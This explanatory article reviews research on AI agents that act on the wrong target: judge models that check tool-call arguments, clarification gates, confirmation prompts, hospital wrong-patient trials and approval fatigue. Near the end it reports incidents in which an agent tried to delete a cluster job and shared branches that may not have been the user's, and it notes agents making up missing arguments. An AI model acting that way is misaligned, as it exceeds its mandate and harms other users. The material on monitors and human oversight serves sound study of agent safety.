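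With a strong checker, the choice is between missing bad runs and stopping successful ones. When asked directly, GPT-5 missed 2.3% of the bad office runs but stopped 45.2% of the successful ones. With ProvenanceGuard's steps, it missed 7.4% and stopped 13.2%. A business that refunds orders all day might prefer ProvenanceGuard's steps, while one that deletes databases might prefer to ask the model directly.

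The researchers found no statistically significant rise in unnecessary stops on incomplete requests, but they caution that 34 good runs are too few to rule one out. Neither benchmark records the agents' plans, so the researchers had GPT-5 reconstruct them from the request, the history and the call. A live agent's own stated plan might be more or less useful to ProvenanceGuard than these reconstructions.

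The procedure took 3.6 model calls per case on average. With commercial models it cost about 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for the direct question. The fastest commercial model took 2.9 seconds per case, and a nine-billion-parameter model on the researchers' own hardware took 7.5 seconds. Only calls that change something need the full procedure, so an agent that mostly searches would rarely need it.

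### Judges that can't see the source

A model that checks calls, often called a judge, may not receive everything the agent did, because developers shorten old tool results to save tokens. OpenAI's software kit for agents, for example, has a component that trims results longer than 500 characters if they came before the last two turns. If that removes the row with the kettle's order number, the judge has to assess `ord_1042` without it.

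In *Judges Follow the Reference* (October 2026), Ma and colleagues measured what happens to correct values in that position. They gave seven judge models one argument at a time, along with the request, the last few steps and the first 1,000 characters of each tool result. Two of the judges, CLM and Jev, are built to return a probability. The other five are general language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and their score for each value was the probability they gave to answering "Yes".

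Judges use very different ranges of scores, so the researchers set each one's threshold at the point where it accepted 80% of all correct values. They then compared acceptance of correct values that appear in the visible conversation with acceptance of other correct values:

Gap(*p*) = *A*(visible) − *A*(*p*)

*A* is the share of correct values that the judge accepts, and *p* is a way in which a value can reach the call without appearing in that visible text. They call the difference the derivation gap. The table gives it in percentage points for the main such route in each of three benchmarks:

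| Judge | Default from the schema (FC-RewardBench) | Only in older or shortened text (ComplexFuncBench) | No matching text (FinTrace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.9 | 66.6 | 28.3 |
| Jev | 20.3 | 59.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.3 | 76.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 14.4 | 74.9 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 36.0 | 57.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.0 | 56.0 | 23.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 50.5 | 80.5 | 32.5 |

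The middle column is closest to the trimmed order list and has the largest gaps. The hire-car ID from deep in a search result was correct, but all four judges the researchers tried rejected it. A guard built on such a judge would block many good calls in long sessions.

Missing text isn't the only cause. In the first column's benchmark, no text was cut and the judges could read the default value in the schema, but they still accepted correct defaults less often than values the user had mentioned. Some of the distrust in the last column may be reasonable, because only 45% of the FinTrace values with no matching text were correct.

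Ma and colleagues next tested whether a judge that can't see a value's source becomes unsure or prefers something else. In 257 cases, they moved a value out of the user's request and into an earlier tool result with eight entries. The request identified the right entry by a detail that only that entry had. In one version the right entry came second, where the judge could see it. In the other it came last, beyond the 1,000-character cut, while a wrong entry remained visible at the top. In the shop example, this is like cutting off the order list after the desk lamp and then asking the judge about the kettle's number.

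The four judges in this test were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct value higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. On a scale of 0 to 100, a judge that guesses scores about 50, and one that always ranks the correct value higher scores 100.

| Test | AUROC, lowest to highest judge |
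|---|---|
| Right entry visible | 91.89 to 99.88 |
| Right entry hidden | 39.80 to 49.03 |
| Right entry hidden, compared only with the visible wrong entry | 26.71 to 39.88 |

When the right entry was hidden and only the wrong one was visible, the judges usually preferred the wrong value, and every judge did slightly worse than guessing. When three of the judges could read the full history, their scores rose to between 98.39 and 99.86.

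Giving a judge the trace of a value can also make its decisions less accurate. For the 59 wrong values on ComplexFuncBench that came from older or shortened text, Ma and colleagues added the passages where each value occurred, with 150 characters on either side. All four judges then gave the wrong values higher scores. Three of them accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59, while the 27-billion-parameter model accepted 2. A passage of that length around `ord_1043` would probably include the word "Toaster", so the three weaker judges seem to accept a value simply because they find it in the text.

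### Working out the value before seeing the proposal

In DeRef, Ma and colleagues' remedy, a second model works out what the value should be from the full history and the tool's schema, without seeing the value the agent has proposed. For each argument, it writes at most three sentences that give the expected value and its source, or state that the context doesn't settle it. The judge then reads those sentences along with its usual shortened text. For the refund, the second model might write, "The `order_id` should be `ord_1042`, which is the kettle in the customer's list of orders."

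With these sentences, the four judges scored between 98.40 and 99.59 on the test with the hidden entry. The full history did as well there, so this result doesn't show that a second model is needed. The ordinary benchmarks give a better reason for it. These are the AUROC scores on ComplexFuncBench:

| Judge | Shortened text | Full history | Shortened text plus expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 63.41 | not tested | 85.55 |
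| Jev | 75.01 | 79.82 | 88.73 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 66.79 | 66.92 | 83.13 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 78.92 | 85.45 | 95.09 |

The remedy improved all four judges on all three benchmarks, by 1.44 to 22.14 points. For every combination of judge and benchmark, it also beat an adaptation of ProvenanceGuard's third step, in which a model looked for the source of the proposed value. The researchers didn't run the rest of ProvenanceGuard, so this isn't a comparison of the two systems.

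Hiding the proposed value makes the second model less likely to endorse a mistake. On ComplexFuncBench, the model named the wrong value as the expected one for 6.6% of the wrong arguments when it could see the proposal and 1.1% when it couldn't. Seeing the proposal raised the average AUROC by 2.7 points on that benchmark but lowered it on the other two.

The judge's accuracy depends on whether the expected values it reads are correct. The researchers replaced correct expected values with wrong ones and left the rest of the text unchanged. On the two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, the judges then accepted correct values in calls 15 to 57 points less often and wrong ones 20 to 58 points more often. So if the second model wrongly picks the toaster, the judge will tend to approve a refund for the toaster. Writing one expected value took about seven seconds on ComplexFuncBench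 with a single graphics processor, while the largest judge needed about an eighth of a second to read it and give a score.

The study scores arguments in recorded calls, so it doesn't measure how many wrong refunds or emails the remedy would prevent in a working agent. It doesn't report results for identifiers separately. Each argument has one correct answer, so the tests don't show how the judges handle a request that fits two people equally well. The checked arguments also don't show which folder or account a call uses when the call doesn't name it. The judges had at most 27 billion parameters, and the largest general-purpose models may behave differently. Ma and colleagues recommend that high-stakes calls still go to a person, or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge.

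## Asking the user which entity is meant

If a request fits two people equally well, more searching and stricter checks won't reveal which one the user meant. The agent can ask, but each question takes up the user's time, and an agent that asked about every name would soon be more trouble than doing the task by hand. Babu and Indukuri propose a gate between choosing a tool and running it, which lets a call through only when the target is clear enough.

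### The gate step by step

For "email Alex about the launch", the gate works like this:

1. The agent chooses a tool, here `send_email`.
2. The gate looks up the entities that the tool needs. An email must have a recipient, who must be a person. A thread and attachments are optional.
3. For each entity that the user mentions, the gate retrieves every plausible candidate.
4. It gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and records the evidence for the best one, such as a job title or a recent message.
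5. It accepts the best candidate, *ê*, only if the score passes a threshold τ and leads the runner-up, *e*₂, by more than a margin δ.
6. If every mention passes and no required entity is missing, the agent sends the email. Otherwise it asks the user.

The test in step 5 is:

*s*(*ê*) > τ and *s*(*ê*) − *s*(*e*₂) > δ

Suppose τ is 0.80 and δ is 0.20. With invented scores, four versions of the request come out as follows:

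| Situation | Alex Chen | Alex Kumar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directory lists Chen on the launch team | 0.93 | 0.35 | Sends to Chen |
| Kumar also looks after the launch's first customer | 0.88 | 0.79 | Asks, because the lead is only 0.09 |
| The user writes "email Alex" and gives no topic | 0.55 | 0.52 | Asks, because both tests fail |
| Chen is a contractor and missing from the directory | Not found | 0.86 | Sends to Kumar |

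In the last row the margin test has no runner-up to compare, so an incomplete search can get the wrong person through the gate.

When the gate stops a call, Babu and Indukuri want a question with details that tell the candidates apart. "Alex Chen on the launch team, or Alex Kumar in customer success?" is better than "Which Alex?", since the user may not know that the company has two. Adding "or someone else?" would help if the search found two people and missed a third.

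### The experiment

Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. They ran each task with five models (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova Premier, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) and six methods. That makes 1,800 runs, or 300 per method.

Four of the six methods had to act. One gave the model the request, the records and the tools. Two first narrowed the list of tools, one by relevance to the request and the other by what the task needed next. The fourth gave the model a list of candidate entities. The other two methods, the gate and a stricter version that also required recorded evidence for each target, could ask the user or decline to act.

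| Method | Right call | Right tool, wrong entity | Asked or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Tools narrowed by relevance | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Tools narrowed by next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| List of candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

The model never chose the wrong tool under any method. Listing the candidates didn't reduce wrong-entity errors, probably because a list with two people named Alex still leaves the model to pick one.

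The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many runs each type of task contributed. For direct action, they give these counts:

| Type of task | Runs | Wrong entity |
|---|---|---|
| The target depends on a date or time | 40 | 40 |
| Nothing in the request or records settles the target | 25 | 25 |
| Shared names, or one name used in several systems | 65 | 13 |
| Document versions, similar accounts, near-duplicate records, and clear requests | 170 | 0 |

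The 13 tasks in the first two rows, out of 60 in total, produced 65 of the 78 errors, so the overall error rate of 26% depends heavily on how many such tasks Babu and Indukuri included. The 25 runs in the second row had no right answer and count as errors because the agent guessed. When acting directly in the other 275 runs, the agent chose wrongly in 53, or 19%.

The calendar tasks in the first row are odd because five quite different models all missed the expected event every time. The models may share a real weakness with time, but some people might also dispute the expected answers.

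Babu and Indukuri describe their figures as diagnostic, not as estimates of how often deployed agents fail. Real records are messier than those in the test, and the tasks leave out payments, infrastructure and medical records. Each run covers a single decision, so the test can't show whether an early mistake would spread through later steps or whether an agent would notice it. They add that different prompts might have made the four acting methods safer.

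No method in the comparison both let a model act directly and told it that it could ask. The drop from 26% to zero may therefore come partly from the permission to ask, not just from the gate's threshold and margin, which the researchers approximated with prompts.

### What the questions cost

The gate acted correctly in 95 runs and asked or declined in 205. Only 25 of those 205 runs were ambiguous. In the other 180, the request and the records identified the target.

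This seems to conflict with the paper's report that the gate never asked unnecessarily. But the paper's measure, "over-clarification", counts only questions about tasks that the researchers had labelled unambiguous. At most 15 of the 60 tasks can have had that label, because the stricter gate acted in only 78 runs and never asked about an unambiguous task. A request that named one of two Alexes clearly enough for a careful reader could still be labelled a "name collision", and then a question about it didn't count as unnecessary.

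The gate also asked the user when the models were in no danger of choosing wrongly. Acting directly caused no errors in 170 runs, but the gate acted in only 95 runs altogether, so it must have held back in at least 75 of those 170.

If the 95 runs that the gate got right were also right under direct action, the 205 deferrals divide like this:

| What direct action did in the same run | Deferrals |
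|---|---|
| Chose the wrong entity, or guessed | 78 |
| Chose the right entity | 127 |

The gate deferred about 2.6 times for each error it avoided (205 / 78). Deferring in 205 runs chosen at random would have caught about 53 of the errors, so the gate did better than chance, but not by much.

The ratio of questions to errors avoided would probably be worse in an ordinary office, where far fewer than 26% of requests go wrong. Suppose one request in 100 would reach the wrong target, and a gate catches all of those but also asks about a tenth of the rest. The user then answers about 11 questions for each error avoided.

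Asking a question is less of a setback if the agent can continue once the user answers. Babu and Indukuri's runs ended when the agent asked, so the 31.7% is the share of tasks the agent completed with the gate and without help. *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) applies the same threshold and margin to what the user wants done. For example, "Handle my dentist appointment" could mean finding it, rescheduling it or cancelling it. The system treats a question as one step of the task and uses the answer in the next step.

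In tests on 120 tasks with seven models, the system completed 97.0% of the tasks, while a version that always pursued the likeliest goal completed 80.1%. The system pursued the wrong goal in 2.5% of runs, compared with 19.4% for the other version. Asking raised the success rate here instead of lowering it, but the tasks differ, and the result doesn't show how often the system would pick the right Alex.

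### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's chosen target is wrong, *H* the harm if it is, and *c* the cost of a question to the user. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *H*

Time is a convenient unit. If answering a question takes the user 15 seconds, the rule gives these limits, with invented costs for the errors:

| Action | Cost of a wrong target | Ask if the chance of error is above |
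|---|---|---|
| Open a document | 10 seconds to open another | Never |
| Draft an email that the user will read | 1 minute | 25% |
| Send an email | 20 minutes of explaining | 1.25% |
| Delete a file that has no backup | 8 hours of rewriting | 0.05% |

By this rule, the gate's 205 deferrals were worthwhile if the average error was more than 2.6 times as bad for the user as being asked a question. That would easily be true of a wrongly sent email, but not of opening the wrong document.

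Babu and Indukuri weight errors by risk only in their scoring, and their gate uses one threshold for every tool. If the gate's scores were true probabilities, the rule would set a separate threshold for each action at 1 − *c* / *H*, which is 0.75 for the draft and 0.9875 for the sent email. Suresh Babu and Shukla describe a variant of their system that moves in this direction by requiring more confidence before it offers tools that write, send, delete or share.

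The rule assumes that the user's answer removes all doubt. If she replies "the one I met last week" and the agent can't tell who that was, the question has taken up her time and achieved little. The value of a question therefore depends on how much it reduces *p*. At the bottom of the table, a tiny chance of error justifies checking with the user even when the agent has a clear favourite, which is a reason to have her approve the chosen target.

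Estimating *p* is also hard for an agent. It may be certain that an address belongs to Alex Kumar but not know whether the user meant him, and a single confidence score can fail to separate the two. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model to estimate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately. It reports that this method made better decisions about when to ask than earlier methods did on several benchmarks.

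### Simulating the answer before asking

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system for deciding when an agent should ask the user what they mean. REVOIR keeps a weighted list of things the user might mean. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answer, updates the list, and estimates how good the agent's best action would then be. It subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading and answering. The agent asks only if the result is higher than the estimated value of acting at once.

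Asking whatever would reduce uncertainty most, a common approach, can lead an agent to ask questions that don't affect its answer. Suppose a user asks for the launch date, and the folder holds two versions of the launch plan with the same date. Asking which version she means would remove all uncertainty about the file but wouldn't change the answer.

REVOIR also takes later corrections into account. If the agent shows a draft addressed to Alex Kumar and the user replies "No, Chen", correcting the mistake has taken her a few seconds, about as long as answering a question would have. When simulated users could correct answers with little effort, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. This reasoning doesn't apply to a message that has already been sent.

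On household planning tasks, REVOIR's plans satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions reached 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did better than an agent that always asked. Language models played the users, and the other test was question answering, so these results are better evidence for REVOIR's method of deciding whether to ask than for how well it would work on tool calls.

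### How often current models ask

Given the option to ask, recent models use it very unevenly. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models on office tasks in a simulated company, with some of the necessary information missing and a tool for questioning the user. Each model had 100 sessions:

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
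| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

The timing of the question matters as much as the rate. An agent that waits until halfway through a task to ask which customer the user meant may already have changed the wrong customer's record. These sessions covered missing goals, constraints and inputs of every kind, so they don't give a separate rate for unclear entities.

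Models may fail to ask the user even when they notice an ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on 575 ambiguous questions with about four interpretations each and found that they recognized ambiguity but rarely asked about it. More reasoning doesn't seem to help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort rose.

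*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier work with similar findings. In one benchmark, ten models all asked for clarification too rarely, and the problem worsened as conversations grew longer. In another, agents given incomplete requests tended to make up the missing arguments.

A test that contains only unclear requests can't detect unnecessary questions, because an agent that always asks would get a perfect score. *AgentAbstain* pairs each case where the agent should hold back with a similar one where it should act. This design would have suited the entity gate, which often asked about tasks that had a findable answer.

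### Asking fewer and better questions

Agents ask some unnecessary questions because they ignore what the records already show. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "call Alex from work". The contact list has two people called Alex but only one with a work number, so the agent doesn't need to ask. If the user then wants to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number, the agent may silently use the default. A question would help here, because the default is her work phone and the message is about party supplies.

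SAGE-Agent compares the tool calls that the request could mean. If an argument could take any of *n* values, each value gets a certainty of 1/*n*. The agent values a question by how much it expects the answer to raise the certainty of the best call. If the request could equally mean either of two people named Alex, each call starts at 0.5. The answer to "Which Alex?" would raise the right call to 1, so the question is worth 0.5 and the agent asks.

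SAGE-Agent discourages repetitive questions by subtracting a penalty for each earlier question about the same argument. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% and changed accuracy by less than 3%.

If the user's first reply is unclear, a second "Which Alex?" is still worth 0.5, but the penalty is now also 0.5, so the question scores zero. SAGE-Agent then stops asking and runs its best candidate call, which has an even chance of reaching the wrong Alex. The formula doesn't include the harm of a wrong call, so it treats phoning the wrong Alex and deleting the wrong file alike. It also counts any argument the model has already filled in as certain, so if the model writes Kumar's number, the formula gives no reason to ask.

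Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, a set of tasks with simulated users. To make a request ambiguous, they took a successful tool call, hid up to three of its arguments and had a model reword the request without them. The questions are therefore mostly about missing details and less about confusable entities. These are the results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Method | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions per task | Correct calls, complete requests | Questions per task |
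|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| The same, with tool details in the prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| Questions chosen to reduce uncertainty | 45.6% | 3.42 | 67.0% | 2.94 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

SAGE-Agent got more calls right than the plain agent while asking about half as many questions, but even the best method got about four in ten calls wrong on ambiguous requests. Every method also questioned users whose requests were complete. The plain agent, GPT-4o with a question tool, asked often, but it asked these users nearly as much as it asked users whose requests were missing information. Gemini 3 Flash had a different fault, which was that it never asked.

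### Training models to ask

Suri and colleagues also used their certainty scores in training on When2Call, a dataset in which a model must respond to each request by asking a question, calling a tool, declining or answering directly. The reward was larger for correct tool calls made when the model was certain and for questions asked when it was uncertain. This raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% after ordinary training without the certainty scores.

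Those figures come from prompting the model for an open answer. When the researchers gave it a list of options, the figure rose from 39.5% to 44.7%. When they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, it rose only from 34.5% to 35.9%. They also reported the best of three training runs. The training evidently changed how the model answers open prompts, but it is less clear that the model got better at judging which requests are incomplete.

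Requests to business software are usually incomplete. Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber (2025) report in *Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky* that about 71% of live tools at the software company SAP have required arguments, and that 76% to 81% of calls to those tools arrive with at least one missing. They also report that 35% to 38% of requests bring up several nearly identical tools.

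Their method, DiaFORGE, generates training conversations in which a simulated employee starts with a vague request and reveals details only when the assistant asks. Each conversation includes the right tool and five close neighbours. After training on 5,000 of these, models held new conversations with a simulated user about 119 tools:

| Model | Right first call | Unwarranted call | No call at all |
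|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, built-in tool calling | 56% | 59% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, optimized instructions | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), untrained | 21% | 0% | 79% |
| The same, after DiaFORGE training | 89% | 3% | 3% |
| The same, trained without the similar tools | 63% | 18% | 19% |

A conversation can count in both of the first two columns, for instance if the assistant makes the right call and then an unnecessary one. GPT-4o called tools rashly under one set of instructions and often failed to call one at all under another. DiaFORGE training cut the share of Gemma's conversations with no call from 79% to 3%, while its unwarranted calls rose from 0% to 3%.

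The last row is the most useful one for wrong-entity errors. Unwarranted calls rose from 3% to 18% when the training conversations had no similar tools. Training on requests with missing details evidently wasn't enough to teach the model to tell near-identical options apart. The same may be true of entities, in which case the training conversations would need to include two Alexes and several launch plans. DiaFORGE didn't include these. Its benchmark also assumes that the right tool is always on the list, much as the gate assumes that the search has found the right Alex.

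Another option is to leave the model as it is and have one agent look for missing information while another does the task. *Ask or Assume* tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming tasks that had details removed. The system solved 69.4% of the tasks, significantly more than a standard single agent.

Most of this work does not directly measure the value of asking a question. *CLEAT* (2026) trains a model to predict that value and uses the predictions to decide which conversations to collect for training. It then trains both the predictor and the agent on paired task outcomes. In the example of the two Alexes, a pair could be one run in which the agent asks which Alex is meant and one in which it sends the email without asking, with the second run scored lower if the email goes to the wrong person.

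## Confirming the target before an irreversible action

Before a call that nobody can undo, a confirmation step shows a person the target that the agent has chosen and waits for approval.

An agent asks a clarifying question before it has settled on a target, and asks for confirmation afterward. A clarifying question such as "Alex Chen or Alex Kumar?" makes the user think about which person she means. A confirmation such as "Send to Alex Kumar?" takes less effort because she only has to notice if the name is wrong, but it is also easy to approve without reading.

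An agent asks a clarifying question only if it notices that something is unclear. A confirmation step can run before every refund, however certain the agent is. It can therefore also catch mistakes the agent hasn't noticed, such as an order number from the wrong row or a call to the wrong database, but only if the confirmation prompt shows the incorrect detail.

### What the prompt shows

Suppose a support worker's agent is about to refund the toaster instead of the kettle. The prompt could take three forms:

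| Design | Prompt | How the worker could catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Raw call | `refund_order(order_id="ord_1043")` | She looks up order 1043 |
| Resolved target | "Refund the toaster, order 1043?" | She notices the word "toaster" |
| Typed name | "Type the name of the item to refund." | She types "kettle", and the server refuses because order 1043 is for a toaster |

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to the misuse in 31. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

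Showing the target's name in a confirmation prompt helps only if the prompt also includes a detail that distinguishes the target from similar ones. "Alex Kumar" may not alert a user who has forgotten that the company has two Alexes, but "Alex Kumar, customer success" might. If a customer bought two kettles, the useful detail is the order date, and for a database it is whether the database is live. The server should take these details from its own records. If the model wrote the prompt, it might repeat its own mistake, for example by describing order 1043 as a kettle when it is a toaster.

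The typed name works best when the prompt doesn't display the answer. If "toaster" is on the screen, the worker may simply copy it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a prompt matters. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four prompt designs and approved or denied 12 proposed actions. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set, such as sending an auditor raw invoice rows when the user had allowed only totals.

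| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

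More information led to fewer bad approvals, though people took longer and rejected slightly more legitimate requests. The last design contained no more facts than the log, so any advantage would come from presentation. Its adjusted rate of bad approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, but that advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

Most of the forbidden actions were not wrong-target errors. The most similar were the one-third that a reviewer could recognize from the call alone, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Participants approved 10 of 40 of these with the log and 7 of 40 with the last design. Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, but real errors are much rarer, which probably makes them harder to spot.

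### The wrong-patient trial

The best controlled evidence on confirming a target comes from hospitals. Doctors order drugs and tests through software, and sometimes they have the wrong patient's record open. The software accepts the order because it is valid, just as a refund tool accepts a valid order number for the wrong purchase.

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) counted wrong-patient orders by looking for orders that a clinician retracted and then promptly placed for a different patient. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. By this measure, clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. The rate was 58 per 100,000 orders, according to *Our Impact*, a Columbia University page about the group's research. Voluntary reports had previously suggested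 about nine errors a year at an average hospital.

The researchers then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. The clinicians had 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011. The first group saw no prompt. The second saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to continue. The third had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.

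Compared with no prompt, the click reduced the odds of an error by 16% (95% interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Because errors are rare, a reduction in odds is almost the same as a reduction in the number of errors, so about 60% of errors remained with re-entry. Re-entry added 6.6 seconds to each session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016).

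The trial counted only mistakes that clinicians noticed and corrected within minutes. It can't show whether the prompts were equally good at preventing the mistakes that nobody noticed, which are the most dangerous.

### Later hospital studies

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a prompt that made clinicians in five emergency departments wait 2.5 seconds before they could click to confirm the patient's identity. The study wasn't randomized, but it compared errors before and after the change and used hospital inpatients as a parallel control. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders* describes a smaller eight-week project in which emergency staff typed the patient's initials and birth year.

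| Prompt | Change in wrong-patient errors | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm | 16% lower odds | Not given |
| Enter initials, gender and age | 40% lower odds | 6.6 seconds |
| Confirm after a 2.5-second delay | 30% fewer, and 24.8% fewer after two years | 4.2 seconds |
| Enter initials and birth year | 35% fewer | 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 with practice |

The delay looks nearly as effective as typing, but only the first two rows come from a randomized comparison. In the eight-week project, staff reported that they often realized they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, so the interruption itself may prevent some errors.

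NEJM Journal Watch reports that the delayed prompt lowered errors from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders and took each physician an average of 2.1 minutes per shift. Green and colleagues estimate that preventing one error took 1.5 hours of physician time, or roughly 1,300 prompts at 4.2 seconds each. That may be a reasonable amount of time to spend keeping a drug from the wrong patient.

A larger randomized trial, *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019), tested a restriction instead of a prompt. It compared clinicians who could open only one patient record at a time with others who could open four, covering 3,356 clinicians and nearly 4.5 million ordering sessions. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, conclude from this trial and several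 other studies that such limits don't reduce errors. Clinicians also worked around the limits by borrowing colleagues' logins or giving verbal orders. US safety guidance has dropped its recommendation of a one-record limit.

Other hospitals made patients easier to tell apart without adding a prompt. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covered about 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the screen showed the patient's photograph, with no added time. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of an error at a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record had a photo. Both studies were observational, so patients with photos may have differed in other ways.

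Hospitals often give newborns similar temporary names, such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". When one intensive care unit added the mother's first name, producing "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. A company with three files called "Launch plan final" could also give them distinct names, which might help both the agent that picks a file and the person who approves the choice.

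### What carries over to an agent's call

In the hospital trial, clinicians checked a patient they had selected themselves, and they usually knew which patient they meant. A user who asks an agent to email Alex also knows which Alex she means, so a prompt with the recipient's full name and job title should help her. A supervisor who approves refunds for a whole team doesn't know what each customer asked for, so she could type "toaster" correctly from the order record and still approve the wrong refund.

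Typing an identifier to confirm a target may also work differently when the agent chose the target. A clinician who enters a patient's initials has to think about the patient before placing an order. An agent's prompt arrives after the agent has finished its reasoning, perhaps while the user is doing something else, so the user has to recall the task first.

The hospital errors were mostly slips by people who would have recognized the right patient. Agents also choose wrongly because a request is ambiguous or a search missed the right person. A user who sees "Alex Kumar, customer success" can tell that this is the wrong person, but a support worker who sees one of two identical kettle orders may not know which one the customer wants to return. The ranking of the prompts, with typing ahead of clicking, is more likely to hold for agents than the percentages are.

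### Why approval weakens with repetition

If an agent is right 99 times in 100, a user who carefully reads every confirmation prompt soon learns that approving is nearly always correct, and reading starts to feel like a waste of time.

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate as 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users may also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they found an error.

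To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than real users. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start, which could explain some of the decline. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it used these findings to justify an automated check that replaces most prompts.

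Green and colleagues' prompt held up much better, losing about a sixth of its effect over two years. It always contained the same question and forced a pause, and it took 2.1 minutes per shift, which implies about 30 prompts. A coding agent can issue hundreds of prompts a day, each about a different command.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports.

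A company can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. To test whether reviewers notice wrong targets, the company could plant a mock refund for the item in the next row.

### Leaving routine approvals to a classifier

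Claude Code's auto mode sends risky actions to a second model that can block them. Anthropic's earlier post describes incidents that the company wants this model to stop. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. In another, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies. Anthropic also describes honest mistakes in which an agent assumes that a shared resource is a test resource or that a branch is its own.

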